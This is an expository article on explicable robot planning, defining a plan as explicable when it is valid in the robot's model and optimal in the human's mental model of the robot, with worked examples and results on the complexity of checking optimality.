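# Explicability of robot plans as optimality in the human's mental model

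## Plans, costs and the human's model of the robot

A robot's plan is explicable if it matches what a person watching the robot would expect it to do. The notion of explicability comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal, usually at the lowest cost it can find. Such a program can work correctly and still produce behaviour that puzzles the person watching.

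*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or stop in front of the window so that its body blocks the sun. Blocking the window may well use the least battery power, which would make it the robot's best plan, but the person who asked for a darker room will still wonder what the robot is doing there. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes with a few sharp moves. The moves are optimal given how well the car senses and steers, but the passenger assumes it drives about as well as a person and finds the manoeuvre reckless.

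The robot planned correctly in both cases, but it used one description of the task and the person judged its behaviour with another. To state exactly how the two descriptions differ, we first need to define what such a description contains.

### What a planning model contains

Most of the work on explicability uses a simple and rather old form of planning model, which goes by the name of STRIPS. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about several years of research in their group, write it as a tuple of five parts:

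M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩

F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the door is open". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), and effects, which consist of the facts it makes true, adds(a), and the facts it makes false, dels(a). The robot can execute a in a state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the result is the state (s ∖ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). I is the state in which the robot starts. G is the goal, the set of facts that must be true at the end, and it usually leaves other facts open. C assigns every action a cost greater than zero, which may stand for time, energy, risk, or anything else the robot should limit.

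A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩ is a sequence of actions. It is valid in M if the robot can execute the actions one after another from I and the final state contains every fact in G. With δ(I, π, M) for that final state, the condition on the goal reads G ⊆ δ(I, π, M). The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions:

C(π, M) = C(a₁) + … + C(aₖ) if π is valid in M, and ∞ otherwise.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) adopts the convention that invalid plans have infinite cost. This is convenient because an invalid plan then has a higher cost than every valid one. A plan is optimal in M if it is valid there and no valid plan in M has a lower cost. A model can have several optimal plans, but they all have the same cost, written C∗(M). A valid plan π is therefore optimal exactly when C(π, M) = C∗(M).

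The notation C(π, M) includes the model M because a plan's validity, cost and optimality all depend on the model used to evaluate it. When a human watches the robot, there are two such models, the robot's own and the human's model of the robot.

### Two models of one robot

The robot plans with its own model, M^R. The human's mental model of the robot, M_h^R, is what the human believes M^R to be. The superscript marks who the model is about, and the subscript marks who holds it.

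M_h^R is easy to confuse with M^H, the model that humans have of themselves and use to plan their own actions. The two can be very different. For example, someone who would never carry a heavy box up the stairs may assume that the robot will. The notation in the literature adds to the confusion, since *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* and some related papers write M^H or M_H for what is here M_h^R. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that M^R and M_h^R also differ in kind. The robot can execute the plans that are valid in M^R, but M_h^R is a model of what the human expects, so the robot may be unable to execute a plan that is valid in it.

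Since both models are tuples of the same form, they can differ in any part. Chakraborti and colleagues motivate their paper on model reconciliation with an example in which the actions differ. The Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. In M^R, the action "move" therefore has both as preconditions, and the action "tuck" achieves both. To take a block from one place to another, the robot picks it up, tucks, moves, and puts it down. In the human's mental model, M_h^R, "move" has no such preconditions, so the human expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put it down. If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in M_h^R, where a plan of cost 3 exists, so the tucking looks like a waste of time. The human's plan is invalid in M^R and has infinite cost there.

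The human and the robot can also disagree about the best plan because they hold different beliefs about the starting state. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti et al., 2019) describes a robot that searches a building after a disaster while a commander follows its progress from outside. Both begin with a map drawn before the disaster, but only the robot finds out what has changed since. The robot has to get from point P1 to point P17. The commander wrongly believes that the passage from P16 to P17 is clear and that fire blocks the one from P2 to P3. The commander therefore expects the robot to go through P7, P15 and P16, but sees it set off towards P2. Both have the same goal and the same idea of what the robot can do, so the disagreement comes entirely from the commander's two false beliefs about the building.

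The human can also be wrong about the goal, or about the costs, as in the darkened room. Not every author allows for all of these errors at once. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that robot and human agree on the costs, which they say is for ease of discussion. Kulkarni and colleagues let the preconditions, effects and costs of actions differ but give robot and human the same start and goal. The definitions above do not depend on either restriction.

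To take M_h^R into account, a robot must estimate it, which requires more than the usual modelling of other people. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017), in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, sort agents by how deep their modelling goes. A goal-based agent has a model of the world. A proactive agent also models its teammates, including their goals and abilities, so it can, for example, move a heavy object out of the way of somebody who could not lift it. Only what they call a social agent also models how its teammates see it. Explicable planning needs this last kind of model, which the robot may get wrong.

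### The observer

Research on explicability mostly treats the human as an observer who watches the robot and judges what it does but takes no part in the task. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) start from a more general problem, in which the human and robot plan jointly, and reduce it to this case by leaving the human's part of the plan empty. They hold that this loses nothing essential, since the robot's part of a joint plan could be judged in the same way. That seems right for a robot that people pass in a hallway, but less obviously so for a human and a robot carrying a table together, because what the human does next depends on what the robot has just done.

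The observer also sees every action of the robot, can tell the actions apart, and believes that they know the goal. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the human believes this because they gave the robot the goal. The belief may still be false. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) note in *Explicability?*, a survey of the neighbouring concepts, that a robot may be pursuing a different goal and achieve the expected one along the way, and its behaviour can then be exactly what the observer expected.

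Two further assumptions concern the observer. The first is that the observer takes M_h^R to be accurate, so when the robot does something odd, they have no reason to suspect that their model is wrong. The second is that the observer can work out which plans are optimal in that model as well as the robot's planner could. This second assumption is strong for any task of realistic size, though it is harmless for three routes through a building.

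### Three routes to an office

In a constructed example, a delivery robot has to bring a parcel to an office through a corridor, through a lobby or by a loop around the outside of the building. The routes split at the first step and meet again only at the office, and the robot cannot turn back. The corridor has 4 steps, all through narrow space. The lobby has 5 steps, of which 2 are narrow. The loop has 7 steps, none of them narrow.

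The human thinks every step costs the robot 1. A narrow step actually costs it 3, perhaps because it has to move slowly to avoid scraping the walls, and every other step costs 1. The lobby route has three ordinary steps and two narrow ones, so it costs the robot 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9.

| Route | Steps | Narrow steps | Cost in the human's mental model, M_h^R | Cost in the robot's model, M^R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
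| Corridor | 4 | 4 | 4 (optimal) | 12 |
| Lobby | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Loop | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 (optimal) |

In the five-part model, F contains one fact for each position the robot can occupy. Each action moves the robot forward from one position to the next. Its precondition is that the robot is at the first position, and its effects are that the robot is at the second and no longer at the first. The initial state I has the robot at the start, and the goal G has it at the office. M^R and M_h^R share all of this and differ only in C. No action leads backwards or from one route to another, so both models have the same three valid plans.

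That is enough to reverse the order of the routes. The loop is optimal in the robot's model, with C∗(M^R) = 7, while the corridor is optimal in the human's, with C∗(M_h^R) = 4. The corridor is the worst of the three routes for the robot, with a cost 5 higher than the loop's. When the robot sets off on the loop, its first step already reveals the route, so the human immediately sees it begin a walk of seven steps when, in the human's model, four would have been enough.

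The survey by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues has a similar example, in which a robot on a grid also cannot go backwards. The observer expects it to go straight to its goal. A detour may be better for the robot because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall, but in the observer's model the detour is only longer.

The delivery robot is in one respect an easier case than the Fetch. It can execute the plan the human expects, though at a higher cost, while the Fetch cannot execute the expected plan at all.

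### Where the term comes from

The work on explicability is somewhat older than the ICRA paper, which Sreedharan and colleagues credit with introducing it. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues posted a first version in November 2015 as *Plan Explainability and Predictability for Cobots* (cobots are robots that share a workplace with people). In the abstract, they asked for plans that do not "surprise" the humans. They added "explicability" to the title in the April 2016 revision, *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. In that revision, unlike in the window example, the robot's lowest-cost way to darken the room was to break the light bulbs.

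Zhang and colleagues put the problem as a compromise between two quantities. The robot should choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′)

where π′ is the plan that the human anticipates, dist is some measure of how far apart two plans are, and the weight α fixes how much the robot will pay to come closer to the expectation. The formula leaves open what the distance is. Because they regarded the human's model as hidden from the robot, Zhang and colleagues did not compute dist from it and instead learned an approximation from the labels that people gave to the actions in example plans.

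The formulation by cost followed soon after. In January 2017, in the paper on model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues observed that one can pose the question of explicability in terms of optimality. Their reason is that if a plan is the best the planner could have found, then a human with the same model and the same powers of reasoning can see that it is, and needs no further explanation. The trouble only starts when the human's model is a different one. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, from August of the same year, has the idea in the notation used here. An explicable plan must be valid in M^R, though it need no longer be optimal there, and it must satisfy

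C(π, M_h^R) ≈ C∗(M_h^R).

Chakraborti and colleagues add that closeness can be measured in ways other than cost, such as by similarity between plans. The choice matters because, when cost is the measure, a plan can share no actions with the one the human had in mind and still count as fully explicable, provided that it has the same cost in the human's mental model. The strict version of explicability replaces the ≈ with an equals sign.

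## The test: valid and optimal in the human's model

In its strict form, the test for explicability consists of two conditions on a plan π:

1. G^R ⊆ δ(I^R, π, M^R): the robot can execute π from its starting state I^R and reaches its goal G^R.
2. C(π, M_h^R) = C∗(M_h^R): π is optimal in the human's mental model.

The difference between the two sides of the equation is the cost gap:

gap(π) = C(π, M_h^R) − C∗(M_h^R)

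The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is optimal in M_h^R. For the delivery robot, the gaps are 0 for the corridor, 1 for the lobby and 3 for the loop. The robot can execute all three routes, but only the corridor passes the test. In a later user study of model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues define the robot's own best plan as inexplicable if it has a higher cost in the human's model than the best plan there. The loop is inexplicable by this definition.

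### Why the test needs both models

The cost equation also tests whether π is valid in the human's model. An invalid plan has infinite cost, so low-cost actions cannot make up for an impossible one. C∗(M_h^R) is finite as long as the human thinks the robot can do the task, so only a valid plan can satisfy the equation. For example, the rescue robot's plan fails in M_h^R at the fire that the commander imagines between P2 and P3, so its gap is infinite.

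Under this convention, if the human believes that no plan reaches the goal, C∗(M_h^R) is also infinite, and every plan satisfies the equation because ∞ = ∞. The test must therefore require C∗(M_h^R) to be finite. Someone who thinks the task is impossible has no expected plan, so any plan that completes it will surprise them.

The robot should still consult its own model even when it knows M_h^R. Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) explain that the human's model may contain plans that the robot cannot execute or that would cost it far too much, so the robot can use that model to guide its planning but cannot rely on it alone. The strict test addresses only the first problem. It uses M^R to rule out plans that the robot cannot execute, but neither condition includes the robot's costs, so the corridor passes even though it costs the robot 12.

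If several plans pass, the robot can still use its own costs to choose among them. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) defines the robot's choice as the plan with the lowest cost in the robot's own model among those most explicable to the human.

### How plans pass and fail

A plan passes if and only if it is valid in M^R and optimal in M_h^R. The examples so far cover the main combinations of these two properties.

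| Plan | In the robot's model, M^R | In the human's mental model, M_h^R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot takes the corridor | valid | optimal | passes |
| Fetch carries the block without tucking | invalid | optimal | fails, the robot cannot execute it |
| Delivery robot takes the loop | valid | valid, but too expensive | fails, gap 3 |
| Rescue robot goes through P2 and P3 | valid | invalid | fails, infinite gap |

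Sometimes the two sets have no plan in common, so the robot cannot pass the test. In the 2020 paper on environments, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a robot waiter that carries orders from a restaurant's kitchen to two booths. The customers expect it to drive between two tables, but it has to go around them, which looks like a detour to anyone who thinks it can drive between them. The Fetch also fails the test because it cannot avoid the tucking that looks wasteful to the human.

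A weaker test would allow the robot more plans. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the most basic version of explicable planning as finding the lowest-cost plan that is valid in both models. Under this test, the rescue robot could use a passage between P5 and P6 after a high-cost action to clear the rubble. The commander knows about the rubble and can follow every step. But the plan is optimal in neither model, and it fails the strict test because the commander still believes a route through P7 is better.

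If a plan is valid in both models, the observer never sees the robot do something they thought impossible, but they may still wonder why it is taking the long way round. Requiring only validity would not rule out any of the delivery robot's three routes, since all of them are valid in both models.

### From whole plans to single actions

An observer who watches the robot at work may become puzzled long before the plan is finished. To capture this, we can test a prefix, the part of the plan already executed. Let spent(p) be what the actions in the prefix p have cost according to M_h^R, and let rest(p) be the lowest cost, also in M_h^R, at which the robot could still reach the goal from there. If it cannot reach the goal any more, or if p itself is not executable in M_h^R, rest(p) is infinite. After p, the action a is explicable if

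spent(p + a) + rest(p + a) = C∗(M_h^R),

where p + a is the prefix followed by the action. In words, the robot must still be able to finish at optimal cost after taking a. Finding rest(p + a) is itself a planning problem, which a planner can solve when M_h^R is known. The gap of a prefix follows in the same way as that of a plan:

gap(p) = spent(p) + rest(p) − C∗(M_h^R)

The loop fails at its first step, when the robot has spent 1 and still needs 6, which makes the gap 3. The lobby also fails at its first step, with a gap of 1. The Fetch fails one action later. After it picks up the block, the human thinks it only needs to move and put the block down, for a total of 3, so the gap is zero. After it tucks, it has spent 2 and still needs 2, so the gap rises to 1 and stays there until the end.

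The Fetch example also shows that an action can pass the test even when no complete plan does. In the survey of neighbouring concepts, Chakraborti and colleagues require an explicable prefix to have a completion in the robot's model and a completion in the observer's model, but the two completions can differ. After the Fetch picks up the block, the human would complete the plan without tucking and the robot would complete it with tucking. A robot that checks only its next action can therefore end up surprising the human in a way it might have foreseen.

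### Why the gap never shrinks

With a fixed model and an observer who plans perfectly, the gap can stay the same or grow as the robot acts, but it can never shrink. Take any way of finishing the task after p + a. If we put a in front of it, we have a way of finishing the task after p. Every total cost that is still achievable after p + a was therefore achievable after p as well, and possibly cheaper ones were too. The lowest total after p + a cannot be below the lowest total after p:

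spent(p + a) + rest(p + a) ≥ spent(p) + rest(p)

Subtracting C∗(M_h^R) from both sides gives gap(p + a) ≥ gap(p). Before the robot acts, spent is zero and rest is C∗(M_h^R), so the gap starts at zero. Once the robot reaches the goal, rest is zero, so the prefix's gap equals the whole plan's gap.

So if a finished plan has gap zero, all of its prefixes did too. For the strict test, it makes no difference whether the observer judges the robot during execution or only afterwards. The timing does matter for other measures, and Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) handle it in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* by giving each time step a weight. If only the last step has a weight above zero, their score depends only on the complete behaviour. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues also describe settings in which the observer does not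 mind odd behaviour during the first few steps. The delivery robot would still fail the strict test in such a setting, because the gap from its first step on the loop is still there at the seventh.

For the same reason, every action after a mistake fails along with it. Once the robot is on the loop, walking straight on is the only sensible thing to do, yet each further step fails the test because no completion costs 4 any more. To find out which action is to blame, one has to look at the increase in the gap. If c(a) is the cost of a in M_h^R and the gap is still finite, that increase is

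c(a) + rest(p + a) − rest(p).

For the loop it is 3 at the first step and 0 at each of the other six.

### Why the literature calls explicability non-monotonic

Chakraborti and colleagues nevertheless call explicability non-monotonic in their survey, meaning that an inexplicable prefix can become explicable as the robot continues, and an explicable one can become inexplicable. This does not contradict the proof, because they have in mind observers who do not satisfy its assumptions.

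One of their reasons is that the observer may be an imperfect planner. Suppose someone knows the building but fails to notice that a winding passage comes out next to the office. When the robot turns into the passage, they overestimate the remaining cost and find the choice odd. When the robot is halfway along, they see where the passage leads, and the choice makes sense. The proof used the true minimum for rest(p), but an observer's estimate of it can drop by more than the cost of the steps the robot has taken in the meantime.

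Their other reason is that the observer may change their mind about the robot. Someone who sees the delivery robot choose the loop might infer that narrow passages have a high cost for it. If they arrive at the correct cost of 3 per narrow step, the loop becomes optimal in their new model, where its gap is 0 instead of 3. Repetition may have a similar effect. In their 2020 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues discount later occurrences of odd behaviour because they assume people are less surprised when they see it again.

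The score can also be non-monotonic because of how some researchers calculate it. In the 2016 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues have people mark each action as explicable or not, then take the share of explicable actions in the plan. Their example is a car that turns left into a parking spot, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The score is 1 after each of the first two actions and 2/3 after the third. The cost gap would also reflect the late signal, since the plan didn't need that action.

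The two measures diverge when good actions follow a bad one. Suppose an observer objects only to the delivery robot's first step on the loop and marks the other six as explicable. The score then rises from 0 to 6/7, while the gap stays at 3. A twenty-step loop with the same single objection would score 19/20, although it is a much worse plan in the human's model. This seems to me a reason to be careful with averages over actions, at least when the observer cares about the whole route.

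### Some completion or every completion

The test for a single action requires that some completion has optimal cost, so it models an observer who gives the robot the benefit of the doubt. Chakraborti and colleagues note that replacing "some" with "every" models a more pessimistic observer, who accepts a prefix only if all its completions are explicable.

With this change, the worst gap never grows as the robot acts, because each action leaves the same possible completions or fewer. Before the delivery robot moves, it could still take any of the three routes, so the worst gap is 3 and a pessimistic observer is not satisfied. After one step into the corridor, only the corridor route is left and the worst gap is 0. A pessimistic observer can therefore only move from doubt to acceptance, whereas a generous one can only move from acceptance to surprise. The two agree once the plan is complete.

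The pessimistic version is hard to use where the robot can wander, because almost every prefix has some absurdly long completion. It must be limited to completions that the observer takes seriously. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) avoids the choice by averaging over all completions, weighted by how likely the observer thinks they are. This average can go up or down as the robot acts.

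### Grading the plans that fail

A yes-or-no test doesn't much help the robot waiter, which fails whatever it does, or a delivery robot trying to avoid the corridor's cost of 12. Both need to know how badly a plan fails.

The simplest change is to go back to approximate equality of cost, which requires a threshold. If the observer tolerates a gap of 1, the lobby passes and the loop does not. The threshold could be absolute or relative, and the choice matters because one extra step is a quarter of the corridor's length, but nobody would notice it on a route of a hundred steps.

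The size of the gap can also serve as the score, which ranks the corridor ahead of the lobby and the lobby ahead of the loop. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that this assumes the robot knows the human's cost function exactly and the human judges plans by cost alone.

People might instead compare what the robot does with what they had pictured. For this case, researchers measure the distance from the robot's plan to the nearest expected plan. Kulkarni and colleagues use three such distances:

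- The action distance is 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|, where A and A′ are the sets of actions in the two plans. It disregards the order of the actions and how often each occurs.
- The causal link distance applies the same formula to links between successive actions, where one action makes a fact true that the next one needs.
- The state sequence distance compares the states that the two plans reach after each step, and counts every step by which one plan outlasts the other as a complete mismatch.

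All three distances lie between 0 and 1, and Kulkarni and colleagues learn from people's ratings how to combine them. These distances can give very different results from the cost gap. Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot can also wait, and the human thinks each wait costs 1. The expected plan is still the plain corridor.

| Plan | Cost gap | Action distance to the corridor plan |
|---|---|---|
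| Corridor | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor with one wait | 1 | 0.2 |
| Corridor with ten waits | 10 | 0.2 |
| Lobby | 1 | 1 |
| Loop | 3 | 1 |

The lobby plan and the corridor plan with one wait have the same gap, but the lobby plan shares no actions with the expected plan, while the corridor plan with one wait shares four out of five. Ten waits are much worse than one by cost but no worse by action distance, because the set of actions is the same. The lobby and the loop both score 1 on all three distances, so none of the distances can distinguish them. All the routes end at the office, but the robot gets there at step 4 by the corridor, when it would still be on its way by either of the other routes.

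The cost gap and the action distance can also disagree about a plan whose gap is zero. Suppose a second corridor, also of 4 steps, leads to the office. If the expected plans include all optimal plans, as in the strict test, both corridors are at distance zero from an expected plan. If the human expects only the first corridor, the second still has a gap of zero but has the maximum action distance. The robot can then use the cost gap to judge whether the human could fault its choice, and the distance to judge whether the choice matches what the human expected. Sreedharan and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that researchers have not agreed on a distance, or even on which plans to count as expected, but consider it reasonable to use the optimal plans as the expected ones and the difference in cost as the distance.

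They also argue that any distance ignores the alternatives. Suppose that two buildings both have a corridor of cost 4 and a loop of cost 7, and that the second also has a dozen routes of cost 5 or 6. The loop has a gap of 3 in both, but a robot that takes it in the second building has passed over many more plans that the observer would have thought better. Sreedharan and colleagues expect the observer to be more surprised there. Their model produces this result because the observer spreads probability over plans, and the additional routes leave less for the loop. The strict test is the special case in which each of the m optimal plans has probability 1/m and every other plan has probability zero.

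### Expected, preferred and safe

To pass the test, a plan has to be what the human expects, not necessarily what the human wants. The literature does not always distinguish the two. In the 2020 paper on environments, Kulkarni and colleagues describe the set of expected plans as capturing the human's preference among the plans that are feasible in the human's mental model. But M_h^R contains the costs that the human ascribes to the robot. Someone who works in the corridor may be sure that the robot will come through, because that is the shortest way, and still wish it would go around the building. For this person, the corridor route has a gap of zero, and the calculation does not include their wish.

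Expected plans can also be dangerous. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* mentions that the human may not know of a safety constraint that makes the expected plan too costly for the robot. Whether the strict test rules out such a plan depends on how the designer has written the constraint into M^R. The Fetch's risk of toppling is written as a precondition, so the plan without tucking is invalid in M^R and fails the test. If the designer had written the same risk as a high cost, the plan would pass, because the test does not use the robot's costs. The delivery robot's risk of scraping the walls is written only as a cost, and its corridor plan passes.

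The test also never compares G^R with the goal the human ascribes to the robot, so a plan can pass even when the two differ. Chakraborti and colleagues add that an observer with a wrong model or an incomplete view may believe the robot is achieving their goal when it is not. The test cannot detect this because it checks the human's goal only in the human's own model.

Finally, passing the test does not show that the human understands the robot. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats behaviour that fits the user's expectations as needing no additional explanation, which is reasonable if the purpose of explaining is to remove surprise. But a robot that takes the corridor every day leaves the human with the false belief that narrow steps have a low cost, and probably strengthens it.

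*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) applies the term to the agent's model instead of its plan. It considers an agent explicable if its intentional model, which describes how it arrives at its intentions, aligns with the human's. By that kind of standard, the delivery robot would remain inexplicable even in the corridor, because it and the human still disagree about the cost of a narrow step.

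## Checking a plan when the human's model is known or partly known

To run the strict test, a robot needs a version of M_h^R that its planner can use. Developers can build one most easily when people learned what to expect of the robot from a source the developers can also consult. If a hospital has a written procedure for how delivery robots move between wards, the developers can encode that procedure as M_h^R. Shared training also helps, because everyone who took the course saw the same demonstrations. Neither is a perfect guide to what people expect, since they forget parts of a procedure and may have seen the robot depart from it.

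The robot may also have M_h^R because it and the human once had the same model. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot whose software update allows new manoeuvres, while its user still expects the old ones. The robot can then use its own model from before the update as M_h^R. One of their test problems involves a Mars rover whose update lets it store several samples at once. A Martian who spied on the rover earlier still believes it must empty its store before it takes another sample.

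Other work assumes that the robot has M_h^R. In their 2020 paper on environments, Kulkarni and colleagues take it as an input, reasoning that developers usually capture a generic model of the user when they deploy a product. Such a model may not fit a particular user well. In their user study of model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues write that human mental models are harder to acquire in task planning, so they have to be learned. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the mental model in this research as the version of the problem that the agent believes the user has, so "known" means only that the robot treats its estimate as correct.

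### The check, step by step

Given such a model, the robot can check any plan π that it can execute in M^R:

1. Start in the initial state of M_h^R and apply the actions of π one after another. If an action has a precondition that is false at that point, π fails.
2. Compare the final state with the goal in M_h^R. If a goal fact is missing, π fails.
3. Add up the costs of the actions, which gives C(π, M_h^R).
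4. Solve the planning problem M_h^R optimally, which gives C∗(M_h^R).
5. Subtract. If the gap is zero, π passes.

If π passes the first two steps, it is a valid plan in M_h^R. C∗(M_h^R) is therefore finite, so the case ∞ = ∞ cannot arise.

The delivery robot's loop fails at step 5 of the check, with a gap of 3. The Mars rover's plan fails at step 1 if the rover takes a second sample while the first is still in its store, because a precondition of that action is false in the Martian's model.

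Steps 1 to 3 are quick. For a plan with 1,000 actions, the robot checks preconditions 1,000 times and updates the state 1,000 times. Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* that, in general, checking whether a plan is valid takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the plan. Step 4 is much harder because the robot has to rule out every plan with a lower cost. A model with n facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so a model with 30 facts can have more than a billion.

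### How hard it is to confirm that a plan is optimal

Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a planning problem has any plan, and also to decide whether it has one with at most k actions. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. Computer scientists usually assume that they are harder than NP-complete problems, though nobody has even proved that they cannot be solved in polynomial time.

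This much memory is enough because a planner doesn't have to store the whole plan. To find out whether N actions can lead from one state to another, it tries every possible state as the halfway point and checks the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory. It splits each half the same way. A plan of a billion actions needs only about 30 levels of halving, but trying all the halfway points takes an enormous amount of time.

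Bylander found that planning stays this hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes easy under much tighter restrictions. For example, if each action has at most one precondition and the number of goal facts has a fixed limit, the relevant search space is small enough for a breadth-first search to find the shortest plan in polynomial time. The delivery robot meets these restrictions because each of its actions has a single precondition (being at the right position) and its goal is a single fact. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with one precondition and one effect, but without the limit on goal facts. This case is NP-hard, and whether it is NP-complete is still unknown.

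A problem can also be easy to solve but hard to solve optimally. To rearrange stacks of blocks, a robot can always put every block on the table and build the new stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Bylander reports from earlier work. An observer who sees the robot unstack everything can therefore tell at once that the plan works, while the robot may need a long search to check whether the plan is optimal in M_h^R.

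These results are about finding plans, whereas the robot already has one and needs to check whether it is optimal. Lin and colleagues show that when every action costs the same, this check is coNP-complete, which is presumably easier than PSPACE-complete. If the plan is not optimal, a shorter one exists and is quick to verify once found. If the robot has only the plan's length, the problem is PSPACE-complete again, because a number with a few digits can stand for an extremely long plan.

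Lin and colleagues measure plans by length, but the strict test uses cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) defines optimal planning with a limit on total cost, written in binary, which brings back the difficulty with short numbers. For example, a plan may consist of one action that costs 1,000,000, while the only cheaper plan has 999,999 actions that cost 1 each.

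A construction by Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *Is This a Good Decision?*, makes the point more precisely. They take an arbitrary planning problem and add a new starting state with two actions. One leads to the original starting state at no cost, and the other leads straight to the goal at a cost higher than any plan that never repeats a state. The one-step plan that goes straight to the goal is optimal exactly when the original problem has no plan. So with costs, certifying even a one-step plan can be as hard as planning itself. (The definition of a model used here requires costs above zero, but the argument still works if the free action has a small enough cost.)

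Accepting plans that are close to optimal doesn't make checking easier. Lin and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan's length is within a given margin of the shortest is as hard as checking whether it is the shortest. A robot that tolerates a gap of 1 may still surprise people less often than one that ignores the gap.

These results concern the worst case, but Eisenhut and colleagues also measured how often a check succeeds in practice. They ask whether a given action begins an optimal plan from a given state. In M_h^R, this is the test for the robot's next action as long as the gap so far is zero. The obvious method is to search for an optimal plan twice, once from the current state and once from the state after the action. Their method searches once and tags every state for which the best path found so far begins with the action. It can stop as soon as all the states still to be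 explored have the tag, or none of them do.

The single search was tested on 3,178 checks built from planning competition benchmarks, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each. It decided about half of them (1,616 to 1,648, depending on the heuristic). It was sometimes far faster than an ordinary search for an optimal plan. With one heuristic, it decided 106 checks in under a tenth of a second each, where the ordinary search took at least a minute or failed. A hallway is much simpler than most competition problems, but a robot with a complicated task would probably run out of time on some checks.

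### Bounds and certificates

The robot can often tell whether π passes the test without knowing C∗(M_h^R) exactly. If it finds any valid plan in M_h^R with a lower cost than π, then π is not optimal and fails. A fast planner that does not guarantee optimal plans is enough for this. To show that π passes, the robot needs a lower bound on the cost of every valid plan. It can get one by applying an admissible heuristic, which never overestimates the remaining cost, to the starting state. If the bound equals the cost of π, then π is optimal and passes.

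Let U be the cost of the cheapest valid plan found so far, counting π, and let L be the lower bound. Then

C(π, M_h^R) − U ≤ gap(π) ≤ C(π, M_h^R) − L.

Suppose the delivery robot's heuristic shows only that the office is at least 3 steps away, so L = 3. The corridor's gap is then between 0 and 1, and the robot cannot determine whether the corridor passes. If the robot has found the lobby route but not the corridor, it can place the loop's gap between 2 and 4, which is enough to reject the loop. A better heuristic with L = 4 would prove that the corridor is optimal.

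The interval shrinks as the robot searches. A∗, the standard algorithm for optimal planning, always picks the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost to explore next. With an admissible heuristic, the highest sum among the explored states is a lower bound on C∗(M_h^R). This bound can rise while a second planner looks for lower-cost plans to reduce the upper bound. Eisenhut and colleagues use the two bounds together to stop searches early.

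Both bounds have to come from M_h^R. A lower bound from the robot's own planning is valid in M^R but may be too high in M_h^R. For example, no route costs the delivery robot less than 7 in M^R. The loop costs 7 in both models, so this bound would make it appear optimal in M_h^R, even though the corridor costs 4 there.

Someone who doesn't trust the robot's planner may want proof that π is optimal. Simulating a plan is an easy way to verify that it is valid, but Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe certifying optimality as "still in its infancy". In their system, a validator first confirms that the plan works and computes its cost. The planner also outputs a certificate that no cheaper plan exists, and an independent program verifies the certificate.

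The certificate contains a statement about states and the cost of reaching them. The planner must prove that the statement is true at the start, that no action can make it false, and that it is false of every goal state reached for less than the claimed optimal cost. For the corridor, one such statement is that reaching a state whose shortest route to the office has j steps costs at least 4 − j. At the start, j is 4 and the cost is 0, so the statement is true. Each step adds 1 to the cost and reduces j by at most 1, so the statement remains true. At the office, j is 0, so the cost is at least 4.

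Dold and colleagues write these statements as linear inequalities over 0-1 variables, which existing proof checkers can handle, and show how A∗ can produce the proofs with modest overhead. Verification takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the certificate, but the certificate can be very long. It proves only that π is optimal in the model the robot used, which may differ from the human's.

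### When parts of the model are in doubt

A robot may know most of M_h^R but be unsure about a few features, such as whether the human knows of a certain precondition. An annotated model marks these features as possible and fixes everything else. Each possible feature is either in the human's model or not, so an annotated model with k of them represents 2ᵏ complete models, which is 1,024 when k is 10 and more than a million when k is 20.

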